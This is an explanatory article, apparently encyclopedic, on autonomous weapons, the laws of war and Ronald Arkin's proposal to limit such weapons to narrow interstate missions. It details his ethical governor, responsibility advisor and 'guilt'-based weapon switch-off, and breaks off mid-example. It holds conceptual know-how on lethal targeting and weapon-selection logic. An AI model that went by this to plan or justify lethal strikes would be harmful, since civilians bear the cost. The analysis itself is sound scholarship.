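# Bounded morality: limiting autonomous weapons to set missions in interstate and counterinsurgency war

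## Autonomous weapons, two kinds of war and the law that covers both

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades, mostly for shooting down missiles, and governments have discussed limits on more capable ones at the United Nations since 2014. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed confining such weapons to the kind of mission they were designed for, an approach he called bounded morality. He thought they were much better suited to wars between states than to campaigns against insurgents. Judging his proposal requires some knowledge of the weapons, the two kinds of war, and the law on who may attack whom.

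### What makes a weapon autonomous

Many debates borrow their definition from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy better known as Directive 3000.09. The Department classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects what to hit after an operator switches it on, however simple its electronics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an attack starts when sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalized description such as the shape, speed or radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Such weapons do not require artificial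 intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department excludes mines from its directive. States at the UN have yet to agree on a definition.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a fairly clear case of an autonomous weapon. It loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of enemy radar, then destroys it. It has a profile of the radar but not of a school, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that it would destroy the radar whether it stood on a military base or on top of a school.

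A remotely piloted drone can do as much damage as an autonomous weapon, but people make the decisions. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper fly it from a ground station, watch the video, choose the target and fire. Horowitz noted that an autonomous Reaper could look identical from the outside, since only the software would differ. In 2016 no military appeared to be planning one.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, sifts imagery and other data and flags possible targets for officers, who decide whether to order a strike with a separate weapon. The ICRC treats such "decision support systems" as a separate subject. AI agents may shift this boundary. Scale AI has described agents that would plan and execute multi-step actions alongside human staff, and Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous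 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, could not place them clearly in the Pentagon's categories.

Weapons also differ in how much a human takes part in an attack. If a human is "in the loop", an operator approves each attack and the weapon engages only the targets the operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. For example, a pilot firing an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, generally selects an enemy aircraft from long-range radar data without seeing it, and the missile then guides itself to the target. If a human is "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Horowitz's example is the close-in weapon system, a gun that protects ships and bases. Its operators normally choose which incoming missiles or planes to fire at, but if too many arrive at once, they can switch on an automatic mode,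 which they can override. If the human is "out of the loop", as with the Harpy, no one is involved after launch.

These labels are less firm than they sound. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, classes the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, as out of the loop because humans monitor and react so poorly compared with the machine. That seems a fair criticism of the middle category, since a veto is much less useful when an operator has a few seconds to use it than when they have ten minutes. The same weapon can also operate at different levels at different times because, as Just Security observed, its autonomy is partly a choice about how to run it. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet in 2023 the firm's chief executive said that the operator still makes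 the final decision on each attack.

When an operator approves a group of targets, it is harder to tell which ones a human has selected. The Pentagon allows such approval for semi-autonomous weapons if the group is specific, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not if it is a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a human has selected those tanks in any useful sense, and the Pentagon has not settled the question. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, so its wording may change.

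American policy does not require any one of these arrangements. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that this does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Much of the later argument is about whether these earlier decisions can be enough.

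### Interstate war and counterinsurgency

Interstate war is armed conflict between states, usually fought by organized armed forces. Counterinsurgency is a campaign by a government or its allies against an armed movement that lives among the population and competes for its support. For a weapon that works from target profiles, the important difference between the two is what its sensors can detect.

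In interstate war, many of the things an army wants to destroy have no civilian equivalent. Civilians don't drive tanks, and few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. Soldiers wear uniforms, live in barracks or at the front, and move in units. The number of civilians nearby varies enormously, because people tend to leave a front line that runs through farmland but often cannot leave a besieged city. Commanders measure success largely by ground held and enemy forces destroyed, so a weapon that reliably hits enemy vehicles contributes directly to success.

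Insurgents are far harder for a sensor to identify. They dress like their neighbours, ride the same motorcycles, sleep at home or in borrowed houses, and put their weapons away between attacks. Civilians are nearly always close by, since the insurgents depend on them for food, shelter and recruits. The number of fighters killed is also a poor measure of success, because the government needs villagers to trust it enough to report a roadside bomb or turn away an armed stranger. If a strike kills a bystander, the loss of trust can outweigh the value of the intended target.

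Horowitz argued that an autonomous weapon is more likely to fail the more it has to tell people apart. He thought an autonomous platform in a confined area of a clear war zone might pose no inherent problem, depending on its programming, but that drones patrolling in search of insurgents would be much riskier to control. Most of the weapons he was writing about did not exist, so he based this on the difficulty of the task rather than on evidence from use.

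### The rules for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main written sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and much of it also binds states as customary law. Three of its rules apply to every attack in either kind of war.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature. Others become military objectives through their use or intended purpose, as a school does when soldiers set up a machine gun in an upstairs window. The ICRC considers target profiles poorly suited to the second kind, because the school's status depends on what people are doing inside it and lapses when they leave. Armed forces seem to have reached a similar conclusion so far. The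 ICRC reports that, with the large exception of mines, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator watching.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for weighing the two. Damage to a neighbouring house might be acceptable in a strike on a divisional headquarters but unlawful in a strike on one sentry. Sensors might help estimate how many people are near a target, but the value of hitting it depends on the commander's plan, which can change while the weapon is in the air.

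Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The operator of a supervised gun can do that, but when nobody is watching the weapon, either someone must have foreseen the change in circumstances or the weapon must detect it and stop.

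All these duties fall on people. In the first edition of its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC accepted that machines can carry out technical tasks but held that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that users who cannot know which strike will happen must assess in advance every strike that could happen across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. They can do this only if they keep the area small and the period and target list short.

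### Who may be attacked

IHL sorts armed conflicts into two classes, which differ in how to identify a lawful human target. An international armed conflict is between states and includes the occupation of one state's territory by another. A non-international armed conflict is between a state and an organized armed group, or between such groups, once the fighting is more serious than riots or banditry.

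In an international conflict, whether a person may be attacked depends mainly on membership in a state's armed forces. Members other than medical staff and chaplains are combatants. The enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are retreating or asleep, until they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly hurt to fight. In exchange, they have the right to take part in the war and, as a rule, become prisoners of war if captured. Anyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and states that have joined the first Additional Protocol must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

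Members of an armed group in a non-international conflict have no such legal status, and their own government can prosecute them for fighting. Their conduct exposes them to attack. Civilians lose protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property; it must cause that harm directly; and the person must do it in support of one side against another. Firing on a patrol meets these conditions, but selling bread to the gunmen does not. Under the same guidance, someone whose continuing role in the group is to fight may also be attacked between operations, while the group's recruiters and fundraisers remain civilians. The United States takes a wider view, under which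 belonging to a hostile armed group can be enough. A programmer who wanted to encode the rule would first have to choose between these readings.

In a war between two states, an autonomous weapon might detect from above a man with a rifle, walking along a trench in the opposing army's uniform. It would have to identify the uniform with confidence and check that he is not a medic, since medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. It would also have to detect whether he was wounded or trying to surrender, which people do in many ways, sometimes clumsily. These are hard problems of perception, and recognizing surrender is partly a matter of inferring his intentions. Still, most of the evidence is in the image. He would be just as lawful a target without the rifle.

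In the second setting the same man, in ordinary clothes, is walking along a path outside a village where a government is fighting insurgents. In 2016 Horowitz thought that robots able to tell a rifle from a stick were still to come. Even a machine that could do this without error could not determine from the rifle alone whether the man was a lawful target. He may be a herder guarding his animals, a member of a pro-government village militia, or someone settling a family feud unrelated to the war. He may have taken money to shoot at a patrol last night and then gone home for good, in which case he was a lawful target during the attack but is now a protected civilian, though the police may still arrest him. Or he may be a full-time fighter, whom the army may attack even when he is not fighting. All five men could look the same on camera. To distinguish them, a machine would have to infer the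 man's history, role and reasons from evidence such as weeks of surveillance or what neighbours say. Human soldiers get this wrong too, but they can sometimes call out to him, or wait.

Interstate and counterinsurgency war differ in degree here. A civilian who shoots at an invading column in an interstate war is also taking a direct part in hostilities, and an autonomous weapon would have the same difficulty classifying him.

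The two legal classes also do not match the two military terms. American and British forces were soon fighting insurgents in Iraq's cities after the 2003 invasion, but the country was under occupation until June 2004, and on the usual view the law of international armed conflict applied until then. A foreign army that helps a government fight rebels at that government's invitation is in a non-international conflict, however many states send troops. Some civil wars look nothing like counterinsurgency. According to a 2021 UN report that Just Security discusses, government forces in Libya used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against supply convoys and retreating troops, perhaps without any data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons only in international armed conflicts would have permitted them in occupied Baghdad but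 forbidden their use against a column of rebel tanks in open desert.

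## The case for robots with a morality limited to their mission

A camera cannot supply most of the evidence needed to classify the armed man on the village path. Arkin proposed keeping autonomous weapons away from such villages, at least for now, and building them for missions narrow enough that a machine could follow the rules without inferring anyone's history or motives.

Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology and had spent his career modelling robots on animal behaviour. In 2006, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office on software that would hold armed robots to the laws of war. The Army helped to fund the work. He made the case for limited use in two short texts, the essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) and *Counterpoint* (2015),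 his side of a debate in the same magazine.

In 2015 Arkin wrote that he hoped nobody would ever need autonomous weapons, and that he would accept a ban if they could not reduce civilian casualties. But he assumed that wars would go on, and he found the number of civilians dying in them intolerable.

### What bounded morality means

Arkin defined bounded morality as "adhering to moral standards within the situations that a system has been designed for", which in his case were particular battlefield missions. He took the phrase from Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), an article on how to build computers and robots whose choices people would find morally acceptable.

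Allen and colleagues described how an engineer might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, some as specific as obeying the speed limit and others as general as never harming a human being. The engineer would then need to find the right constraints and a formula for settling conflicts between them. The resulting machine would behave inoffensively as long as it met only the kinds of situation its designers had predicted.

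The same article describes an incident that shows what happens otherwise, though it uses the incident to make a slightly different point. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not try to use one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific. The card company's computer detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there, and flagged the account as suspicious. The rule was sensible for catching thieves, but it did not fit a customer who had not used that card on the way. Allen called the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

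*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* applies the term "bounded morality" to people, who rely on rules of thumb because they cannot calculate every consequence of what they do. This usage follows the economist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Arkin instead uses the term for limits on where a robot operates. Allen and colleagues had described a weakness of one engineering approach, and Arkin turned it into a condition of use: if a robot behaves well only in the situations its designers foresaw, commanders should send it only into those.

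Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, drew a related distinction between operational and functional morality. In Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009), a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and decide in advance what it should do. Once they can no longer predict its behaviour, it needs functional morality, meaning that it must process moral considerations itself when choosing an action. Yale Scientific, a university magazine, gives the example of a robot that cares for the elderly. Its designers can foresee that a patient will refuse medication, so they can program the response. If they had not foreseen the refusal, the robot would need functional morality to weigh the patient's wishes against the danger of a missed dose.

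Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, applied the distinction to weapons. The people who design and deploy an operationally moral robot evaluate the consequences of its actions, work out which rules apply, and rank conflicting rules beforehand, so the robot does none of this itself. Lin and colleagues expected the first autonomous military robots to have such limited tasks that programming in the relevant rules would be enough. They doubted that this would last, because robots would gain autonomy, their technology would become too complex for engineers to predict how they would react to new inputs, and armed forces might use them in settings that were too complicated to anticipate or that nobody had designed them for.

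The robot Arkin had in mind seems to fall between Wallach's two terms, though neither of Arkin's texts uses them. It depends on a narrow mission, as an operationally moral machine does. But its software would include an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed attack against encoded law and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire), so the robot itself would have to determine which rules applied. Arkin did not think this made it a moral agent. If it broke the law, he would hold people responsible, whether scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders or soldiers.

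### The argument from soldiers' conduct

Arkin did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers regularly break IHL, and neither legislation nor better training has stopped them.
2. A machine that complies with IHL better than soldiers do is an improvement, even if it makes mistakes.
3. Within narrow missions, engineers can eventually build such a machine without reproducing all of a human being's moral faculties.
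4. Better compliance means fewer dead civilians.

He concluded that research should continue and that a ban would be premature. If the robots proved better, armed forces might even have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin relied on the historical record of atrocities and a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq for his claim about soldiers. He also listed explanations for war crimes from military lawyers and other writers. Units that have lost many comrades seek revenge. Officers rotate too quickly to lead well, and orders are unclear. Troops are young or badly trained, have no clearly defined enemy, learn to use degrading names for the people they are fighting, feel pressure to report a high body count, or, in some cases, enjoy killing. Arkin said he had the utmost respect for soldiers and thought that modern war put them in conditions for which no human being was designed. He concluded that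 "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The resulting standard is comparative. In 2013 Arkin proposed that a robot should outperform humans in adherence to IHL "without mission performance erosion". The last condition matters because a robot that never fired would break no rules on attack but would be useless to an army. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a later and sympathetic restatement, requires a robot to perform as well as the average human soldier.

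This may not be the right bar. Allen and colleagues discussed a test in which an examiner tries to tell a person from a machine by reading descriptions of their actions. They noted that a machine could pass and still fall short, since behaving like a human might be too low a standard. Arkin asked for robots that behave better than humans, but he did not specify how much better or which humans. An army-wide average includes frightened nineteen-year-olds and people who never fire a shot. If a robot is built only to clear rooms, the natural comparison is with the trained team that would otherwise clear them, which is presumably harder to beat.

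Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier to engineers meeting the standard but expected it to happen "not soon and not easily". He said two of the hardest problems were telling targets from non-targets on the spot and recognizing people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded or surrendering. He called his laboratory's work "baby-steps", a proof of concept that his group had tested only in simulation.

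Arkin's third premise was a forecast when he made it. He defended it partly by analogy, pointing out that people had built supersonic aircraft, submarines and space stations. In 2015 he went further, telling his fellow AI researchers that if they collectively declared that no machine could ever exceed human morality, even in narrow battlefield situations, they would in effect be declaring artificial intelligence itself unattainable. This argument proves less than he wanted, because a researcher could expect machines to match people at nearly everything and still doubt that anyone could show, before a war, that a particular robot would recognize a clumsy surrender through smoke. A narrow mission reduces that doubt by giving engineers fewer situations to test, but does not remove it.

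Better compliance with the laws of war may also fail to reduce civilian deaths, though Arkin treated the two as equivalent in 2013. Proportionality permits attacks that kill some civilians, so a weapon that complied perfectly could still increase the number killed if it was cheap enough for commanders to order many more attacks. Arkin's argument works best when the number of attacks stays the same and robots replace soldiers who would have complied less well.

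One of Arkin's examples avoids most of these difficulties. It is a weapon that decides when *not* to fire, such as a cruise missile sensitive enough to its surroundings to call off its own attack. A person has already chosen the target, and the software can only cancel the strike. If it works, it helps the attacker meet its duty to suspend an attack when circumstances change. If it cancels wrongly, the army loses a missile and perhaps an opportunity. Arkin also compared autonomous weapons in general to precision-guided munitions, whose use in cities Human Rights Watch had described as a moral imperative. He thought the same reasoning might one day oblige armies to use autonomous weapons, and found it odd that the organization wanted to ban them before research had settled the matter.

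### Why a robot might behave better

Arkin gave six reasons to expect better conduct, and they hardly changed between the 2013 essay and his chapter in a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA 2017).

Arkin's argument always began with self-preservation. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores signals to slow down, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber or just confused may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot confused drivers. Arkin pointed out that a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target, and that a commander can sacrifice it without reservation. It could therefore follow a policy of "first do no harm". In 2015 he added that robots could use different tactics, taking far greater risks than a person could to find out whether someone was hostile.

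Arkin also argued that engineers can build a robot without the anger, fear and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes, and that they can try to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under pressure force new information to fit what they already believe. He linked this failing to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls, and to combine reports from many sources before firing, faster than any person could.

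The last reason is that a robot working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might discourage them. This may well be true, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

The argument from self-preservation has a similar problem. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, and its operator, safe in a ground station, has no need to shoot first either. Arkin knew that abuses continued even when operators were out of danger, and he cited reports that blamed drone operators for the deaths of Afghan civilians. Autonomy adds freedom from the operator's emotions and biases, faster reactions, and the ability to carry on when the radio link fails. The last two are mainly military advantages, and in his chapter for UNODA, Arkin listed them among the pressures pushing armed forces towards autonomy, separately from his ethical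 reasons.

All six are also possibilities that depend on how the robot is designed. Arkin usually worded them that way, writing that robots "can be designed" without emotions or "need not be vulnerable" to premature conclusions. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* makes this dependence on design explicit. In Arkin's scheme, a robot holds its fire in cases of uncertainty, but another country's armed forces could make firing the default.

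### The limits he proposed

In 2015 Arkin wrote that armed forces should use autonomous weapons only on specialized missions where bounded morality applies, such as room clearing, countersniper operations, or guarding a perimeter in the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the fortified strip between North and South Korea.

The DMZ is the simplest of the three. Lin and colleagues described a sentry robot for it that tracks intruders even by starlight and carries a machine gun, which either a soldier or the robot can fire. Anyone who enters the zone is automatically presumed an enemy, so the robot does not have to separate friend from foe. Its mission is narrow because people have already decided who counts as a target. But North Korean soldiers have occasionally crossed the zone to defect, and a sentry that cannot recognize surrender could kill someone the law protects.

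The other two missions are more demanding for the machine. In countersniper work, a robot might locate a gunman by the sound or flash of his shot, which is also good evidence that he is taking part in the fighting. Clearing a room means entering a building where fighters, residents and wounded people may all be present, and deciding within seconds how to treat each of them. The moral problem can be as hard as any in war, even in so small a space. Soldiers also clear rooms and hunt snipers in counterinsurgencies, which is hard to reconcile with the next limit.

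Arkin recommended using autonomous weapons in high-intensity interstate warfare and not in counterinsurgencies, "to minimize likelihood of civilian encounter". Because this reason concerns where civilians are, it would apply even to a robot that was quite good at telling civilians from combatants. He could instead have argued that uniforms and tanks are easier to identify than insurgents.

Arkin's wording was weaker in 2013. He wrote that ethical autonomous robots were not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which he described as typically counterinsurgencies, and that achieving them for interstate war would take considerable time and effort. He may have meant only that the technology would arrive too late for Iraq and Afghanistan, or that interstate war should come first. By 2015 he had plainly excluded counterinsurgency from the recommended uses, but he did not say whether it might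 be allowed later.

He also wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them. This would put robots where they could report misconduct, as he hoped they would, and keep people in a position to notice when something has gone wrong. It also has a drawback that he did not discuss. A robot alone can wait to see whether a stranger is hostile, because the worst outcome for its own side is a wrecked machine. If it is leading four soldiers through a door, waiting puts them at risk too, and their commander may want it to shoot sooner.

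Arkin added that designers should let a person override the robot while it is operating, which would put a human "on the loop". He presented this as a way to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase widely used in the UN debate. The override is most useful in slow missions such as guarding a perimeter. It is harder to reconcile with his view that battle is becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions.

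### A moratorium, then gradual use

Arkin preferred these limits to a ban partly because he doubted that a ban would work. In 2013 he considered autonomous weapons probably inevitable unless international law forbade them, and he suggested that a prohibition might be no more successful than Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. He also thought existing IHL seemed adequate at first glance, because it already barred any weapon that could not meet its requirements of distinction and proportionality.

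He did support a moratorium. In his 2013 essay he endorsed the one that the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had called for, so that the technology would have to meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it. In 2015 he wanted the moratorium to last at least until states had agreed on definitions and it was clear whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He now wanted it to cover development as well as deployment, but in the same article he asked for a robust research programme. Presumably he meant that laboratories could study the problem but companies should not build the weapons. He did not explain where research would end and development begin, which is hard to determine for software.

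What both texts call graded introduction would follow the moratorium. Arkin contrasted it with "haphazard deployments" and thought it should be standard policy. But neither text specifies which mission should come first, what results would justify moving to a harder one, who would judge those results, or whether a bad result would send the weapon back a stage. In 2008, Lin and colleagues had expected armed forces to grant robot vehicles autonomy as their confidence in them grew, but they did not set out stages either. Confidence is a poor criterion by itself, since an army can gain it from a long run of missions in which the robot never met a civilian.

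The evidence for the first stage would have to come from outside war. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* suggests that manufacturers should demonstrate compliance in realistic trials, much as regulators require tests of airliner control systems. This would suit bounded morality fairly well, because a narrow mission gives testers a definite list of situations to test, though someone would still have to decide whether the list was complete.

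### Later statements

Arkin's 2017 chapter for UNODA does not mention bounded morality, interstate war, counterinsurgency or a moratorium. Most of it surveys research on ethical software, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He acknowledged that the work is difficult because ethical and legal rules are abstract and often conflict, and their terms mean different things in different contexts. He thought the technology might be feasible for battlefield use in "a decade or two", or between about 2027 and 2037.

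In the Boston Globe article *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) kept most of his earlier position. He still wanted robots to work with soldiers, now also because a human presence would keep people from forgetting how terrible war is. He still favoured a moratorium until the weapons proved safe and effective, and a ban if they could not reduce civilian harm. He did not mention the distinction between interstate war and counterinsurgency.

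Arkin had also changed his standard slightly. In 2013 he had asked that robots adhere to IHL better than soldiers do, but now he wrote that they should outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties". The newer test is closer to what he cared about, because it counts civilians who die in lawful attacks. It is also harder to apply before a war, because casualties depend on how often and where commanders use the weapon.

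## How a robot would be kept within its mission's rules

Commanders could enforce most of Arkin's limits by sending the robots only where those limits allowed, but he also wanted software that would hold a robot to the rules during a mission. He described the whole design in 2007, and over the next few years his group at Georgia Tech, the Mobile Robot Lab, built prototypes of three parts of it. A responsibility advisor briefs the operator before launch, the ethical governor checks each attack before the weapon fires, and an ethical adaptor switches off weapons if an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. The lab's web page for the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the goal as "an artificial conscience". The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits, which suggests a more modest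 goal.

### Turning laws into constraints

The governor can apply only rules that someone has written in a form a computer can test. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call these rules constraints and divide them into prohibitions and obligations. Each constraint is a short record with a description in ordinary language, a note of where the rule comes from, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. One of their examples protects cultural property. Its description forbids attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, among others. Its logical condition tests only whether the robot has identified the target and whether the target is near a cultural landmark. If both are true, the prohibition applies.

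Prohibitions come from both the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, which require the robot to attack specific targets such as enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. The prototype stores the laws of war in long-term memory, since they rarely change, and the orders for the current mission in short-term memory.

The robot's short-term memory would hold the limits of its mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) propose that commanders confirm "kill boxes", the areas where the robot may fire, before the mission and encode them as constraints. Commanders would also list the permitted targets and target classes in advance, and the robot would have to confirm each target again before firing. A robot ordered to attack tanks in one valley would have no authority to attack tanks in the next valley or people on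 foot in the first. Someone would have to load different rules before sending it on a different mission.

This boundary includes only what someone thought to encode. A robot can easily compare its target's coordinates with the edges of a kill box. But if refugees start using the valley road, the box doesn't change and the order to attack tanks still applies. Arkin defined bounded morality in terms of situations, and a place on a map is only a rough substitute for a situation. The robot would have to use its sensors and its estimate of civilian harm to detect whatever the boundary leaves out.

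### Checking a proposed attack

The robot's ordinary control software proposes a response, and the governor sits between that software and the weapons. The proposed response is ρ, the set of all possible responses is P, and the subset of P that is lethal and unethical is U. The governor must ensure that the robot never carries out a response in U. If ρ is in U, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", ∅, which means not attacking.

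The difficulty is working out whether ρ is in U. The program does this in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The perception software supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty figure, and the people planning the mission set the threshold. Below the threshold the robot may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, the attack stops there. If the reason is that the target is wounded or has surrendered, the robot notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner.
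3. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release position that would keep civilian harm within the permitted level. If there are none, the robot does not attack.

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the first and last steps also succeed.

The third step is stricter than the law, which generally lets a soldier attack a lawful military target without a specific order to attack that type. Arkin and his co-authors thought legal permission was not enough for a robot, partly because they wanted to trace each use of force to an order that a person had written and accepted. If the rules don't mention a target, the robot doesn't attack it and continues its mission.

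This default protects everyone outside the target list, but not those a careless definition puts on it. If a programmer forgets to list an enemy vehicle as a target, the robot ignores it, and the army loses an opportunity. If the programmer forgets a prohibition, or defines a target class so broadly that it includes farm trucks, the robot may attack something it should have left alone.

### The funeral scenario

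Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on several imaginary missions. In one, an uncrewed aircraft patrols a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones. There are no important targets in the area, so the mission permits little civilian harm. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, which made it easy to see when the governor intervened.

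The aircraft finds enemy fighters attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software proposes an attack. The governor converts the sensor data and the map into simple statements: the robot has identified the target, it is a group of fighters, it is in the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark, because the program counts the cemetery as one. The attack passes the first step. At the second, the prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks applies, so the governor blocks the attack before the program checks the obligation to attack groups of fighters, and tells the commander which constraint applied.

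The researchers based the scenario on a real event, reported by the Associated Press in 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The scenario therefore shows that the program could reproduce a decision people had already made, given the same facts, but not that a robot would do better than people.

### Choosing a weapon and where to release it

Arkin based the fourth step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention", which requires attackers to avoid aiming at civilians and also to deliberately try to reduce the harm to them. The governor therefore searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions.

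In the prototype, a person rated each target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table set how much civilian harm the robot was allowed to cause at each level. The limit was none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. Under this design, the software would estimate the damage, but a person would already have made the hardest judgment in proportionality by deciding how much the target is worth.

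A second simulation tests the search. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, which weigh about 500 pounds each. The program rules out every release position that would damage either building, then finds one where the bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi. Since the mission permits limited civilian harm, the governor allows the attack.

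The result depends heavily on the order in which the program tries weapons. It starts with the most effective one and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable position for the first. In the made-up statistics, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and endangered them within 20 feet. Four Hellfires would have had about a 59 percent chance if each hit or missed independently. A commander might reasonably have accepted those odds to spare the taxi, but the program chose the bomb without considering the missiles. That seems a fairly serious gap, since attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. Engineers could fix it by having the program compare all the weapons before choosing one, but someone would then have to decide how much military effectiveness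 to give up for each civilian spared.

### What the operator has to accept

Arkin wanted someone to take responsibility for each mission before it began. The responsibility advisor is essentially a series of screens that the operator must complete:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of their last training, which the program verifies.
2. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
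3. They read the mission's obligations one at a time and confirm each, with news stories about similar cases as background.
4. They do the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. They type their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the constraints to the governor.

The advisor also handles overrides. Arkin and colleagues would let one operator stop an attack immediately, without explanation. Two authorized people, ideally the operator and their superior, would have to separately approve forcing an attack that the governor had blocked. The operator would first have to read and acknowledge each rule they were about to break, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point the robot would count as an extension of the soldier, who would be responsible for what it did.

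They had misgivings about allowing an override at all. They took from Walzer the idea that a leader facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war, but added that it might be wiser to leave out an override for such cases. In their view, the system could then err only by not firing. Leaving it out would prevent wrongful attacks made through the override, but the governor could still approve an attack on someone the sensors had misidentified.

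In a small test of the advisor, an experimenter posed as a new user and tried two missions. One was based on the funeral, and the other on video of an Apache helicopter crew firing on insurgents and being told to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The researchers planned further experiments to test whether people who used the advisor would follow the law more closely. That question is more important, because after many missions users can start ticking the boxes in a careful briefing without thinking about them.

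### Switching off weapons after a bad outcome

The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that go wrong. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it caused and compares it with its earlier prediction. If the harm is clearly worse than predicted, the robot raises a number that the researchers call "guilt". Criticism from the operator can also raise this number. The researchers stress that the robot feels nothing and that the number only changes its behaviour.

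Each type of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive types have the lowest thresholds. Once guilt passes a threshold, the robot can't use that type for the rest of the mission. If guilt reaches the maximum, the robot loses all its weapons and can only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. Guilt never falls during a mission, but an operator can override the restriction.

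In the published example, an uncrewed helicopter bombs a target and expects no civilian harm. Soldiers nearby then find that the bomb has killed two civilians, and the robot detects that it has badly damaged a civilian building. The program multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results, and scales the total by the mission's importance:

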